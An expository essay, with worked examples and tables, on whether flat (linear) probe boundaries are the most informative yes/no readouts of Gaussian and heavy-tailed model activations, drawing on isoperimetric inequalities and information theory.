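# Are linear probes the most informative binary readout of heavy-tailed model activations?

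## Linear probes, yes/no readouts and mutual information

A linear probe is a classifier that researchers train on the internal numbers of a neural network to detect a property of the input, such as whether a prompt asks for help with a cyberattack or whether a document answers a query. The probe multiplies each internal number by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Geometrically, this rule divides the space of possible internal states with a plane, and every state on one side counts as a yes. A curved surface could also divide the space, and for some distributions it does better. The size of its advantage, if any, depends on what information the yes/no answer is meant to capture and on how often the internal numbers take extreme values.

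Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced linear probes for image-recognition networks. They trained a separate linear classifier on each layer's output without changing the network. In ResNet-50, probe error fell from 94% after the first residual block to 31% after the last.

Probes have since been used on language models and in products. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect cyber-offensive prompts sent to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their findings informed the misuse probes that Google now runs in Gemini. Probes are attractive mostly because they need little extra compute. The model already produces its activations when it processes a prompt, so the only added computation is the probe's own arithmetic.

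### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass a vector of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position.

Many probes on language models read the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this as the sum of the token's embedding (the vector the model looks up for that token at the start) and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer reads the current sum r, computes an update Δ from it, and adds the two to give r + Δ. These vectors have hundreds of coordinates in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

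### From a weighted sum to a flat boundary

Write x for the activation and w for the probe's list of weights. The probe score is the weighted sum

w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d,

and the probe returns yes when the score exceeds a threshold t. Take two coordinates, weights (3, 4) and a threshold of 5. The activations (1, 3) and (5, 0) both score 15, because the step from one to the other is at right angles to w, and no step at right angles to w changes the score. All the activations that score exactly 5 therefore lie on one straight line perpendicular to w. With three coordinates the line becomes a plane, and with thousands it becomes what mathematicians call a hyperplane ("plane" will do here). The region of yes answers is everything on one side of it, a half-space.

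The same flat boundary underlies published yes/no probes that look more elaborate, as they often do. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives the general form as logits = Wh + b, where h is the activation and each logit is a raw score for one possible answer. With only two possible answers, only the difference between the logits matters, and that difference is again one weighted sum plus a constant. *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal* (2026) uses a typical yes/no probe, a logistic regression trained at every layer of the model to tell whether a document is relevant to a query. Logistic regression converts the score into a probability that always rises with the score, so a cut-off on the probability is equivalent to a cut-off on the score, and the boundary stays flat.

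Averaging a linear probe's scores over tokens also keeps its decision boundary flat, because the mean score equals the score of the mean activation. The simplest probe that Kramár and colleagues test works this way. Some of their other designs take a maximum over tokens or pass each activation through a small neural network first, so their boundaries are not flat.

Researchers usually choose linear probes for reasons other than a belief that a plane is optimal. *LLMs Encode Relevance* prefers them for "diagnostic clarity rather than maximum predictive performance". *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025) gives the related reason that a simple probe is less likely to learn the task by itself and so produce results that are wrongly attributed to information already in the model.

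Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that linear probes should work because a transformer's own components read the residual stream largely through linear maps. They conclude that any feature passed through such a map must sit in the same subspace (a fixed set of directions) in every context. Their theorem assumes that the feature is linearly decodable, so their experiment is more informative. They trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, with a small neural network in place of the usual linear output. That network reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. In runs where the model arranged the numbers in a circle, the linear probe succeeded too. Activations can therefore contain an answer that no linear probe can recover, although ordinary language models, unlike this one, have linear outputs.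 Neither the theorem nor the experiment shows whether a single threshold along a good direction is the best yes/no rule.

### Measuring a yes/no answer in bits

Comparing one rule with another requires a measure of how good an answer is. Three rates describe any binary readout, meaning any rule that turns an activation into yes or no:

- The base rate π is the share of inputs in which the concept is present.
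- The false-positive rate α is the share of concept-absent inputs on which the readout returns yes. It depends only on the background, the distribution of activations when the concept is absent.
- The detection rate β is the share of concept-present inputs on which the readout returns yes.

Mutual information combines the three into one number. It starts from entropy, which measures uncertainty. For a yes/no variable that comes out yes with probability p, the entropy in bits is

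H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the most a yes/no variable can have. An event with a probability of 1% has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, since a guess of "no" is nearly always right. The mutual information between the readout and the concept is the average drop in uncertainty about one of them on learning the other:

I = H(q) − πH(β) − (1 − π)H(α), with q = πβ + (1 − π)α.

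Here q is the overall share of yes answers. The first term is the entropy of the answers, and the other two subtract the entropy that remains when we know whether the concept is present.

Suppose the concept is present half the time, and the probe score is Gaussian with variance 1 and mean +1 when the concept is present, −1 when it is absent. The natural threshold is zero. A score exceeds zero with probability 15.9% when the concept is absent and falls below zero equally often when it is present, so the false-positive rate α is 0.159, the true-positive rate β is 0.841 and the error rate is 15.9%. Half of all answers are yes, so the entropy of the answer is 1 bit. Once we know whether the concept is present, the remaining entropy is H(0.159) = 0.63 bits, so the readout carries about 0.37 bits about the concept.

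A rule that is right 84% of the time conveys so little information because nobody knows which of its answers are wrong. A readout that errs on 1% of balanced inputs carries 0.92 bits rather than 0.99, and one that errs on half of them carries none.

Moving the threshold in the example from 0 to 1 cuts the false-positive rate to 2.3%, but it also lowers the detection rate to 50% and the information to about 0.25 bits. The base rate matters even more, and it is low for monitors of rare misuse. If the threshold is 0 and the concept occurs in only 1% of inputs, the false-positive and detection rates are the same as in the original example, but about 95 of every 100 yes answers are false alarms. The readout then carries 0.016 bits out of a possible 0.08.

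Thresholding the score also discards information. In the balanced example, the unthresholded score carries about 0.49 bits about the concept, against 0.37 for the yes/no answer. Alain and Bengio cite the data processing inequality, by which processing a signal can never add information about its source. The activation therefore carries at least as much information about the concept as the score does, and the score at least as much as the final answer. Flat and curved boundaries both produce a single yes or no, so a curved boundary can only recover information that a plane loses and can never provide more than the activation contains.

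Mutual information doesn't account for how much each kind of mistake matters. Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds by minimising a weighted sum of false positives and misses, with the most weight on false positives from ordinary traffic. The rule with the highest mutual information may therefore not be the one a company would deploy.

### Heavy tails

A distribution is loosely called heavy-tailed if it produces extreme values far more often than a Gaussian with the same variance. The strict definition requires its tails to decay more slowly than any exponential, meaning that for every λ > 0, e^(λx) · P(X > x) grows without limit as x grows.

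Excess kurtosis is a common measure of tail weight. To calculate it, we subtract the mean from each value, divide by the standard deviation, average the fourth powers of the results, and subtract 3 so that a Gaussian has an excess kurtosis of 0. Values near the mean contribute almost nothing to the average of fourth powers, so the measure depends mainly on outliers. The table compares three distributions, each rescaled to a variance of 1. Student's t distribution has heavier tails when its degrees of freedom parameter is lower, and it approaches a Gaussian as the parameter rises.

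| Distribution | Excess kurtosis | Farther than 4 standard deviations from the mean | Farther than 6 | Farther than 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0 | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 500 million | rarer than 1 in 10²² |
| Laplace | 3 | 1 in 290 | 1 in 4,800 | 1 in 1.4 million |
| Student t, 5 degrees of freedom | 6 | 1 in 280 | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 20,000 |

The Laplace distribution, two exponential curves back to back, is heavy-tailed only in the loose sense, because its tails decay exponentially. Student's t is also heavy-tailed in the strict sense, because its tails decay as a power of the distance. The two are nearly the same at four standard deviations but differ by a factor of about 70 at ten, so a measurement that stops at moderate distances may not distinguish them.

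Excess kurtosis has its own weaknesses. It is infinite for Student's t distributions with more than two and at most four degrees of freedom, even though their variance is finite. In a sample, a single observation can determine its value. If one of 1,000 numbers lies far enough from the rest, the excess kurtosis is about 995, whatever the other 999 are.

Kurtosis describes a single variable, but an activation is a vector, so a claim that activations are heavy-tailed could refer to individual coordinates or to the probe score. One can be heavy-tailed when the other is not. If a score adds up 1,000 independent Laplace coordinates with equal weights, its excess kurtosis is only 3/1,000, so it is nearly Gaussian. Real coordinates are not independent, so summing them may reduce kurtosis much less. Kurtosis also depends on the choice of axes. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the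 residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. This would generally change the kurtosis of each coordinate, but it would not change the probe score if the probe's weights were rotated too.

### Reporting the activation and reporting the concept

So far, we have used the yes/no readout to detect a particular concept. We could instead ask which yes/no rule gives the most information about the whole activation vector in a single bit, without any particular concept in mind.

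In *Neural decision boundaries for maximal information transmission*, Sharpee and Bialek studied this problem for a neuron that receives a stimulus with many dimensions and, in a short window of time, either fires or stays silent. They looked for the boundary between firing and silence that maximises the mutual information between the response and the stimulus. Without noise, any two firing regions that capture the same share of stimuli would be equally informative, whatever their shapes. With a small amount of noise, the best boundary is a plane for Gaussian stimuli and generally curved for other distributions.

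For a probe, the inputs are instead labelled by whether a concept is present, and the yes or no should carry as much information as possible about the label. Alain and Bengio illustrated the distinction with a picture of a savannah that may or may not contain a lion. The answer to "Lion or no lion?" carries at most one bit, however many pixels the picture has, and information about the pixels themselves "would be a different problem".

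The two aims can require different cuts. Suppose an activation has two independent coordinates. The first is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10 and is independent of the concept; it might track document length. The second is the score from the worked example, centred on +1 or −1 according to whether the concept is present. A cut at zero on either coordinate splits the activations in half. Because the activations are more spread out along the first coordinate, a little noise flips only about a sixth as many answers there as on the second, so the first cut gives more information about the activation. But it carries zero bits about the concept, while the second carries 0.37 bits.

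Both of those cuts are planes, but they depend on different information. The best yes/no readout of the activation depends on how activations are distributed overall, so finding it requires no labels. The best readout of the concept depends on how much more probable each activation is when the concept is present than when it is absent (the likelihood ratio). The classical result that planes are best for Gaussian signals concerns reporting the activation, whereas researchers build probes to report a concept. That result therefore does not justify linear probes, and a proof that planes fail for heavy-tailed signals would not by itself count against them.

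## Why a flat boundary is best for a Gaussian signal

Sharpee and Bialek derived their result about Gaussian signals in 2007 for small noise, and a related theorem covers any amount of noise. Both results identify the best boundary for a fixed share of yes answers.

### Noise matters only near the boundary

Let x be a signal with d coordinates and probability density P(x), and let a readout return yes when x falls in some region G. A little noise disturbs the signal before the decision, so an x near the edge of G sometimes gets the wrong answer. The information the answer carries about x is

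I = H(q) − H_noise,

where q is again the overall share of yes answers and H(q) is called the response entropy. The noise entropy, H_noise, is the average uncertainty about the answer that remains for someone who knows x exactly.

Sharpee and Bialek hold q fixed because each spike uses energy, so a neuron's metabolism may set its average firing rate. A company with a limited number of human reviewers would similarly fix the share of prompts it flags. With q fixed, H(q) is the same for every region, so the most informative region is the one with the least noise entropy.

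Far from the boundary, small noise practically never changes the answer, so those signals add nothing to the noise entropy. On the boundary the answer is a coin toss, with 1 bit of uncertainty. Sharpee and Bialek therefore count 1 bit inside a thin strip around the boundary and zero outside it. If the noise has size σ, and σ is small enough that the density barely changes across the strip, then

H_noise ≈ σ ∫ P(x) ds,

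where the integral adds up the density over the whole surface of the boundary. The exact width of the strip depends on the kind of noise. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ it works out at about 2.6σ, but the factor is the same for every boundary and doesn't affect which one wins. The problem is now purely geometric: among all regions that contain a share q of the signals, find the one with the smallest boundary integral. A good boundary is short and runs through places where signals are rare.

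### The condition for an optimal boundary

Suppose we push a small patch of the yes region's boundary outward by a distance δ along its outward unit normal n. The region gains probability Pδ per unit of area. If the boundary is curved, the patch stretches or shrinks, and its area changes by the fraction κδ, where κ is the mean curvature, defined here as the sum of the d − 1 principal curvatures. The patch also moves to a place with a different density, which changes P by the fraction (n·∇ ln P)δ. So the boundary integral rises by κ + n·∇ ln P for each unit of probability the region gains.

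On an optimal boundary this exchange rate has to be the same everywhere. If it were higher at one point than at another, we could pull the boundary in at the first point and push it out at the second, keep q unchanged and end up with less noise entropy. Calling the common rate −λ gives Sharpee and Bialek's equation:

λ + κ + n·∇ ln P = 0.

The constant λ depends on q. The equation is local, since it relates the curvature at each point to how fast the density changes there.

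For a Gaussian whose coordinates are independent with variance 1, ln P is −|x|²/2 plus a constant, so its gradient is −x and the equation becomes

λ + κ = n·x.

A plane has zero curvature, and because its normal is the same everywhere, n·x equals the plane's distance r from the centre at every point. Every plane therefore solves the equation, with λ = r. A sphere of radius R around the centre also solves it, with λ = R − (d − 1)/R, because κ = (d − 1)/R and n·x = R are both constant. With most other densities, n·∇ ln P varies along a typical plane, so the plane does not solve the equation. This happens with the exponential inputs that Sharpee and Bialek also study.

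The paper gives circles and straight lines as the only smooth solutions. In three or more dimensions, cylinders also satisfy the equation. But a cylinder has the same boundary integral as a sphere in fewer dimensions, so comparing planes with spheres in every dimension also covers cylinders.

### Planes against spheres

The equation finds every boundary that no small adjustment improves to first order, much as a zero slope marks both the peaks and the valleys of a curve. We still have to compare the candidates. A plane at distance r from the centre has the boundary integral

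e^(−r²/2)/√(2π),

whatever the dimension. For a circle of radius R in two dimensions it is R·e^(−R²/2). The table gives both at three shares of yes answers.

| Share of yes answers | Plane | Circle, yes outside | Circle, yes inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.399 | 0.589 | 0.589 |
| 10% | 0.175 | 0.215 | 0.413 |
| 1% | 0.027 | 0.030 | 0.140 |

The plane has the lowest value in every row, though the difference in bits is small when the noise is small. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01 and an even split, the plane's answer carries about 0.990 bits about the signal and the circle's about 0.985. Sharpee and Bialek plotted the same comparison across values of q and several dimensions, and the plane did better throughout.

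A sphere is still worse than a plane in higher dimensions. At an even split, its boundary integral falls from 0.589 in two dimensions to 0.568 in ten, then levels off at 1/√π, or 0.564, which is √2 times the plane's. The sphere does worse because the same noise flips more answers when the quantity being thresholded is less spread out. A plane sets a threshold on one coordinate of the signal, which has a standard deviation of 1, while a sphere sets a threshold on the signal's length, which has a standard deviation of only about 0.71 in many dimensions.

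### The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality

So far the plane has beaten only spheres and cylinders. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Sudakov and Tsirelson and, separately, Borell proved in the 1970s, deals with every other shape at once. Among all regions that contain a given share of a Gaussian distribution, a half-space has the smallest boundary integral. In symbols,

∫ P(x) ds ≥ φ(t),

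where φ is the one-dimensional Gaussian density and t is the threshold that a share q of a standard Gaussian exceeds. It is the counterpart of the ordinary isoperimetric theorem, by which a ball has the least surface for its volume. The ball loses its advantage here because the Gaussian density falls away from the centre, so a boundary that extends to infinity picks up very little probability out there. Together with the strip approximation, the inequality proves that a half-space is the most informative region at any fixed share of yes answers, as long as the noise is small.

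A much weaker guarantee now exists beyond the Gaussian. According to the Kannan–Lovász–Simonovits conjecture, the best flat cut of a log-concave distribution is within a universal constant factor of the best cut of any shape. Zhang (2026) announced a proof in *Solving a 31-year-old grand challenge in mathematics*. Log-concave distributions have tails that decay at least exponentially fast, so the guarantee doesn't cover strictly heavy-tailed signals.

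### Any amount of noise

The strip argument breaks down when the noise is comparable to the signal, because then no part of the space is safely far from the boundary. Kindler, O'Donnell and Witmer (2015), in *Remarks on the Most Informative Function Conjecture at fixed mean*, treat noise of any size. They take two standard Gaussian vectors x and y with correlation ρ in each coordinate,

y = ρx + √(1 − ρ²) z,

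where z is an independent standard Gaussian. A readout f turns x into yes or no, and its quality is the mutual information between f(x) and y. It makes no difference which vector we call the noisy one, because the pair is symmetric. Additive noise with standard deviation s corresponds to ρ = 1/√(1 + s²), after rescaling. Their theorem is that, for every ρ from 0 up to but not including 1, no readout with a given share of yes answers is more informative than a half-space with the same share.

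When the noise is as strong as the signal (s = 1, ρ ≈ 0.71), a half-space that splits the signals evenly carries 0.28 bits, while a sphere that does the same carries only about 0.13 bits in high dimensions. Strong noise makes the shape of the boundary matter more, at least in this comparison.

Kindler and colleagues credit the Gaussian case to earlier work, since it follows from a theorem that Borell published in 1985. The deduction, which Regev suggested and Eldan and Lee found independently, starts from the probability u(y) that the answer was yes, given y. The information is H(q) minus the average of H(u(y)), so the best readout maximises the average of the convex function −H(u), which is larger when u(y) is closer to 0 or 1. By Borell's theorem, half-spaces maximise the average of any function of u that is both convex and increasing. −H is not increasing, but adding a large enough multiple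 of u makes it so. This doesn't change which readout is best, because the average of u(y) is always q and every readout's score therefore changes by the same amount. −H also becomes infinitely steep at 0 and 1, which is handled by replacing it with straight lines near both ends and then shrinking the replaced parts to nothing.

The theorem ranks boundaries at a fixed share but does not determine which share is best. Kindler and colleagues expected an even split to be best overall but did not prove it. Their expectation holds at both extremes of noise. With very little noise, the information is mostly response entropy, which is largest at an even split. With very strong noise, the information in a half-space is proportional to φ(t)²/(q(1 − q)), which is also largest at an even split.

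### The same result on a sphere

*Remarks on the Most Informative Function Conjecture at fixed mean* proves a new theorem for a signal x spread uniformly over the surface of a sphere. The noisy copy y comes from a random walk (Brownian motion) along the surface that starts at x. Among regions that give the same share of yes answers, none is more informative than a cap, which is the part of the sphere inside a half-space.

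The proof reshapes an arbitrary region into a cap without ever losing information. Pick a point on the sphere to serve as the pole, and a mirror plane through the centre. The mirror pairs up the points of the sphere. Wherever exactly one point of a pair belongs to the yes region, give the yes to the point on the pole's side. This operation, called polarization, has three useful properties:

- It leaves the share of yes answers unchanged, because each pair has as many yes points as before.
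- At each mirror pair y and y′, it leaves the sum u(y) + u(y′) unchanged and never brings the two values closer together. This is because a random walk is more likely to end near its starting point than far away, so collecting the yes points on one side raises u on that side and lowers it on the other.
- The convex function −H therefore never has a lower total over the pair, since two numbers with the same sum and a wider gap give a convex function a total at least as large.

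So a single polarization can't reduce the information. Repeating it with different mirrors gradually moves the yes points towards the pole. Kindler and colleagues use a 1976 argument of Baernstein and Taylor to show that the limit is a cap. They derive the Gaussian theorem from the spherical one. If a point is uniform on a sphere of radius √N in N dimensions, its first few coordinates approach a Gaussian distribution as N grows, and a cap defined by one of those coordinates becomes a half-space.

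The spherical case matters for probes because many transformers rescale each residual-stream vector to a standard size before passing it to a layer, and researchers may rescale activations to constant length before training a probe. Vectors of constant length can't be Gaussian, so the Gaussian theorem doesn't strictly apply to them, but the spherical theorem shows that a flat boundary is still best if every direction is equally likely. A spherically symmetric signal meets this condition after rescaling even if its length was heavy-tailed, because rescaling discards the length. Activations that cluster in particular directions still cluster after rescaling, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

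### Strings of bits

The title of the 2015 paper refers to a problem about bits that Kumar and Courtade (2013) posed in *Which Boolean Functions are Most Informative?* Given n independent fair bits and a noisy copy in which each bit flips with probability p, they conjectured that no yes/no function of the original bits carries more information about the noisy copy than a single original bit, which carries 1 − H(p). In one of their examples, each of n stocks is equally likely to double or go bankrupt, and a gambler can ask an oracle that has seen a noisy version of the outcome one yes/no question. The conjecture implies that the best question is about a single stock.

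With three bits and p = 0.1, a single bit carries 0.53 bits of information about the noisy string, the majority vote of all three carries 0.46, and the parity of two of them (whether they differ) carries 0.32. Checking every function this way soon becomes impossible, because there are 3.4 × 10³⁸ functions of seven bits. Kumar and Courtade found operations that simplify a function without reducing its information, which left 44,315 candidates to check, and none of them violated the conjecture.

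Several groups proved it in September 2026, using different methods:

- Vu and Tran (2026), in *Dictators are most informative*, and Mahdavifar and Beirami (2026), in *The Most Informative Bit and Beyond*, track how a function's information changes as the noise falls. Near zero noise, a function that was ahead of the single bit would have to stay ahead all the way to zero. But there the single bit carries a full bit, and no yes/no answer can carry more.
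- Chen, Gohari and colleagues (2026), in *A Proof of the Most Informative Boolean Function Conjecture*, reduce the problem for strings of every length to one inequality about pairs of random variables, and establish that inequality with computer assistance. They verified the whole proof in Lean, a program that checks proofs.
- Kramer and Saglam (2026), in *On the most informative Boolean function under noise*, give a much shorter proof by induction on the number of bits.

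OpenAI released two further proofs in October. The proof by Kramer and Saglam also yields a bound for each share of yes answers q. With ρ = 1 − 2p, the information is at most

ρ²H(q) − (ρ² − 1 + H(p)) · 4q(1 − q),

which equals 1 − H(p) at an even split and never exceeds it.

If the bits are −1 and +1, reading off one bit is a planar cut with the rule x₁ > 0. The input is far from Gaussian, since each coordinate takes only two values and has an excess kurtosis of −2, the lowest possible. A non-Gaussian signal therefore doesn't necessarily require a curved boundary. But this result supports planes less strongly than the Gaussian theorem does, because the signals sit only at the corners of a cube, and many curved surfaces separate those corners exactly as the plane does. The plane's direction also matters here, unlike for a Gaussian with equal variances. The majority vote is a planar cut too,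 x₁ + x₂ + x₃ > 0, but it is less informative than the single bit.

The theorem also does not identify the best function at every share. Kumar and Courtade made a stronger conjecture about this, which implied that at a share of 1 in 2ᵏ the best rule outputs yes when k chosen bits all equal 1. Chandar and Tchamkerten refuted it, and Kindler and colleagues then showed that a revised version also fails. A threshold on the sum of many bits is more informative than the k-bit rule when yes answers are rare enough and the noise is strong enough. Kramer and Saglam have a conjecture, still unproved, that a threshold on one coordinate is best at every share for signals spread uniformly over a solid cube, with noise that redraws some coordinates at random.

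The advantage of single coordinates also depends on the report being one bit long. Mahdavifar and Beirami found rules, built from error-correcting codes, that beat selecting k coordinates for every k of 8 or more.

### The best plane need not follow a concept

In the Gaussian theorems above, the signal has the same variance in every direction, so planes in all directions do equally well. When the signal's coordinates are correlated, Sharpee and Bialek report that the best plane is perpendicular to the axis of largest variance. To see why, take a plane with normal w, and let s be the standard deviation of the signal along w. At a given share of yes answers, the plane's boundary integral is φ(t)/s, so doubling s halves the noise entropy. A curved boundary can't do better, because stretching a round Gaussian by at most s_max in any direction divides a boundary integral by at most s_max, and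 the plane perpendicular to the widest axis gets that full reduction.

This ranking assumes that the noise is equally strong in every direction. If the noise covariance is proportional to the signal covariance, we can rescale the axes until each has the same variance in every direction, and then all directions are equally informative again. The best plane therefore depends on the noise, and a language model's activations have no obvious noise distribution. Rounding error and irrelevant differences in wording are both candidates, and they could favour different planes.

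With equal noise in every direction and an even split, the best report of a Gaussian activation is the sign of its first principal component, measured from the mean. A concept affects this result only through the variance it adds, which is π(1 − π) times the squared distance by which it shifts the average activation, where π is its base rate. For example, a concept that shifts activations by 5 standard deviations of the background adds 6.25 background variances along its own direction if it is present in half of inputs, but only 0.25 if it is present in 1%. A rare concept can therefore have almost no influence on which plane gives the best report, even if it is easy to detect with labels. In this example, a threshold halfway along the shift misclassifies only 0.6% of inputs.

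## How the best boundary changes when the signal is not Gaussian

Planes are the best boundaries for a Gaussian signal because of how its density falls off, so a signal with a different density may need a different boundary. We can quickly check this with the boundary equation, λ + κ + n·∇ ln P = 0. The goal is still to report the activation itself, and the noise is small and equally strong in every direction.

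### A test for planes

The curvature κ of a plane is zero, so the equation becomes n·∇ ln P = −λ. A plane can therefore be optimal only if ln P changes at the same rate perpendicular to the plane at every point on it.

Suppose the density P depends only on the distance ρ from the centre, and write g(ρ) for ln P. On a plane at distance r from the centre, ln P changes at the rate g′(ρ)·r/ρ in the direction perpendicular to the plane. Since ρ varies along the plane, this rate is constant only if the plane passes through the centre (r = 0) or if g′(ρ) is proportional to ρ, which makes the density Gaussian from distance r outwards.

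The multivariate Student t distribution shows how the test fails. With ν degrees of freedom in d dimensions, its density is proportional to (1 + ρ²/ν)^(−(ν+d)/2), and the rate is

−(ν + d) r / (ν + r² + s²),

where s is the distance along the plane from its closest point to the centre. For a standard Gaussian the rate would be −r everywhere. Here it is strongest at the closest point and fades to zero far out, so every plane off the centre fails. If yes is on the far side, we can improve the plane by pulling it away from the centre at the closest point and pushing it forward far out. The boundary then starts to wrap around the centre.

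A complete wrap is a sphere with yes on the outside. The table compares boundary integrals for 5 degrees of freedom.

| Share of yes answers | Plane, any dimension | Circle in 2 dimensions, yes outside | Sphere in 1,000 dimensions, yes outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.380 | 0.479 | 0.035 |
| 10% | 0.128 | 0.109 | 0.007 |
| 1% | 0.011 | 0.008 | 0.0005 |

In two dimensions, the circle is more informative than the plane once the share drops below about 27%. In 1,000 dimensions, the sphere is much more informative even at a 50/50 split, where the plane goes through the centre and passes the test.

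The sphere does well because a Student t vector is a Gaussian vector multiplied by a random scale that all its coordinates share. In 1,000 dimensions, the vector's length has a standard deviation of about 16, while the signal along any one direction has a standard deviation of 1.3, so the same noise flips a binary readout of the length far less often than a readout of one direction. The length may have nothing to do with any concept of interest. Rescaling the activations to constant length removes the sphere's advantage, so planes are best again.

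Lighter tails do not make off-centre planes optimal, because the test rules them out for every rotationally symmetric, strictly log-concave density except the Gaussian. *On the isoperimetric problem in Euclidean space with density* points out that a sphere around the centre is unstable for all of these densities, including the Gaussian. *On isoperimetric sets of radially symmetric measures* (2010) computes the best boundaries numerically for exponential power laws, whose density falls as e^(−ρ^α), and reports that spheres around the centre are not optimal when α exceeds 1. For α above 1, the best boundary at an uneven split is therefore neither a centred sphere nor a plane, unless α is 2.

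### Independent coordinates

When the coordinates are independent, ln P is a sum ψ₁(x₁) + ψ₂(x₂) + …, so its rate of change across the plane x₁ = t is ψ₁′(t). This rate is the same at every point on the plane, so axis-aligned planes pass the test at every threshold, however heavy the tails are.

Tilted planes rarely pass the test, and Barthe, Bianchini and Colesanti (2011), in *Isoperimetry and stability of hyperplanes for product probability measures*, found all the exceptions for smooth densities. If the coordinates share one non-Gaussian distribution, a tilted plane can pass only if it weights exactly two of them, with weights of equal size. If that distribution is symmetric, such a plane always passes when it goes through the centre. A plane that weights three or more coordinates passes only if those coordinates are Gaussian with the same variance. This is because the test requires ψ₁″(x₁),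 ψ₂″(x₂) and ψ₃″(x₃) to be equal everywhere on the plane. We can hold x₁ fixed and still vary x₂, so ψ₂″ must be constant, which makes the density Gaussian. A typical probe weights hundreds of coordinates, so it would fail if they were independent and non-Gaussian.

### The Laplace signal in two dimensions

Sharpee and Bialek worked out one non-Gaussian case in full, two independent Laplace coordinates with density

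P(x, y) = ¼ e^(−|x|−|y|).

They chose it because it approximates many signals from natural environments. Its tails are heavy only in the loose sense.

Within each quadrant the gradient of ln P is constant, and the boundary equation has explicit solutions there: curved arcs and some straight lines. A complete boundary joins pieces from different quadrants smoothly at the axes. Two kinds of curve matter:

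- A closed contour is a rounded square around the centre. With yes outside, it flags signals in which either coordinate is extreme in either direction.
- An open contour turns a corner in one quadrant and runs off to infinity as straight lines in the two neighbouring ones. It flags signals in which x or y is large and positive.

Another family of open curves bends across two quadrants, but it is never best.

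At an even split, a cut along an axis has a noise entropy of 0.5 in units of the noise level, and a diagonal cut through the centre has √2/4, or about 0.354. The density has a ridge along the axis, where it decays as e^(−s) with distance s from the centre. It decays faster along the diagonal, as e^(−√2 s), so less probability lies near that boundary. The table extends the comparison to uneven splits, using Sharpee and Bialek's formulas.

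| Share of yes answers | Parallel to an axis | Diagonal line | Open contour | Closed contour, yes outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.354 | 0.354 | 0.385 |
| 30% | 0.300 | 0.277 | 0.255 | 0.259 |
| 10% | 0.100 | 0.109 | 0.095 | 0.095 |

The open contour straightens as the share of yes answers approaches one half. At exactly one half it becomes the diagonal, and only there is a straight line best. Sharpee and Bialek conclude that open contours are best when the share is nearer one half, and closed contours are best when it is below about 20% or, by symmetry, above about 80%.

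Their ranking of closed contours above open ones is doubtful. At 10% their formulas give 0.0946 for the open contour and 0.0947 for the closed one, and the open contour is also slightly better at 20%. Either way, the gain over a straight line is modest. At 30% the best curve has 8% less noise entropy than the best line, or about 0.0006 bits less if the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.01.

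The best boundaries change shape again when several readouts are used together. Fitzgerald and Sharpee extended the method to this case in *Maximally informative pairwise interactions in networks* (2009). For Gaussian signals, the best boundaries are planes at right angles to one another. For two readouts of a uniform signal in two dimensions, they are two overlapping circles. For the Laplace signal, the boundaries have kinks where they cross, and their shape changes with the noise level. At an even split, though, the best pair is the two diagonals through the centre.

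### Axis-aligned cuts that a ripple can improve

An axis-aligned cut passes the test at every threshold, but the test covers only first-order changes. Suppose we ripple the plane x₁ = t by a small amount u that depends on the other coordinates and averages zero. The ripple makes the boundary longer, which adds noise entropy in proportion to the average squared slope of u. It also moves parts of the boundary into regions of different density, which reduces noise entropy in proportion to −ψ″(t) times the variance of u. The flat cut is stable if no ripple gives a net reduction in noise entropy.

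For coordinates with a common distribution, Barthe and colleagues show that this happens exactly when

−ψ″(t) ≤ λ_gap,

where λ_gap, the spectral gap, is the lowest possible ratio of a ripple's average squared slope to its variance.

One of their examples is the logistic distribution, which has exponential tails and a spectral gap of 1/4. If a share q of the answers are yes, the density at the threshold is q(1 − q), and −ψ″ is twice that. The flat cut is therefore stable only if 2q(1 − q) is at most 1/4, which requires q to be below 14.6% or above 85.4%. Between those shares, a rippled boundary is more informative than the flat one.

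For independent Student t coordinates with ν degrees of freedom, the spectral gap is zero because a ripple in the boundary can be arbitrarily gentle far out in the tail. An axis-aligned cut is then stable only where ln P curves upwards, which happens at thresholds more than √ν from zero. With ν = 5, the share of activations on one side of the cut must be below 3.8% or above 96.2%.

A stable cut may not be the best one. For the Laplace signal, ψ″ is zero everywhere except at the peak, so every axis-aligned cut away from the centre is stable against small ripples. The open contour is still more informative than all of these cuts. Their stability doesn't rule this out, because the contour is not a small deformation of an axis-aligned line.

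### Only Gaussians favour axis-aligned cuts at every share

*Characterization of Gaussian measures by the isoperimetric property of half-spaces* (Bobkov and Houdré, 1999) shows that when two or more coordinates are independent and have the same distribution, the half-spaces x₁ ≤ c always have the best boundary only if that distribution is Gaussian. Here, the best boundary is the one whose region gains the least probability when we add every point within a distance h of it, compared with all regions of the same probability. The half-spaces must be best for every starting probability and every h.

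Their proof is short when the distribution is symmetric and has finite variance. Let ξ and η be two independent coordinates. The half-planes x₁ ≤ 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 each contain half the probability, and after enlargement by h they contain P(ξ < h) and P((ξ + η)/√2 < h). If the axis-aligned half-plane is optimal, the second probability is at least as large as the first for every h, so the tails of (ξ + η)/√2 are nowhere heavier than those of ξ. The variance of a symmetric variable ξ is 4∫ h·P(ξ > h) dh, with h running from 0 to ∞, so if the tails of (ξ + η)/√2 were lighter over any range of h, its variance would be smaller than that of ξ. But the two variances are equal, so ξ and (ξ + η)/√2 have the same distribution, and only a Gaussian has this property.

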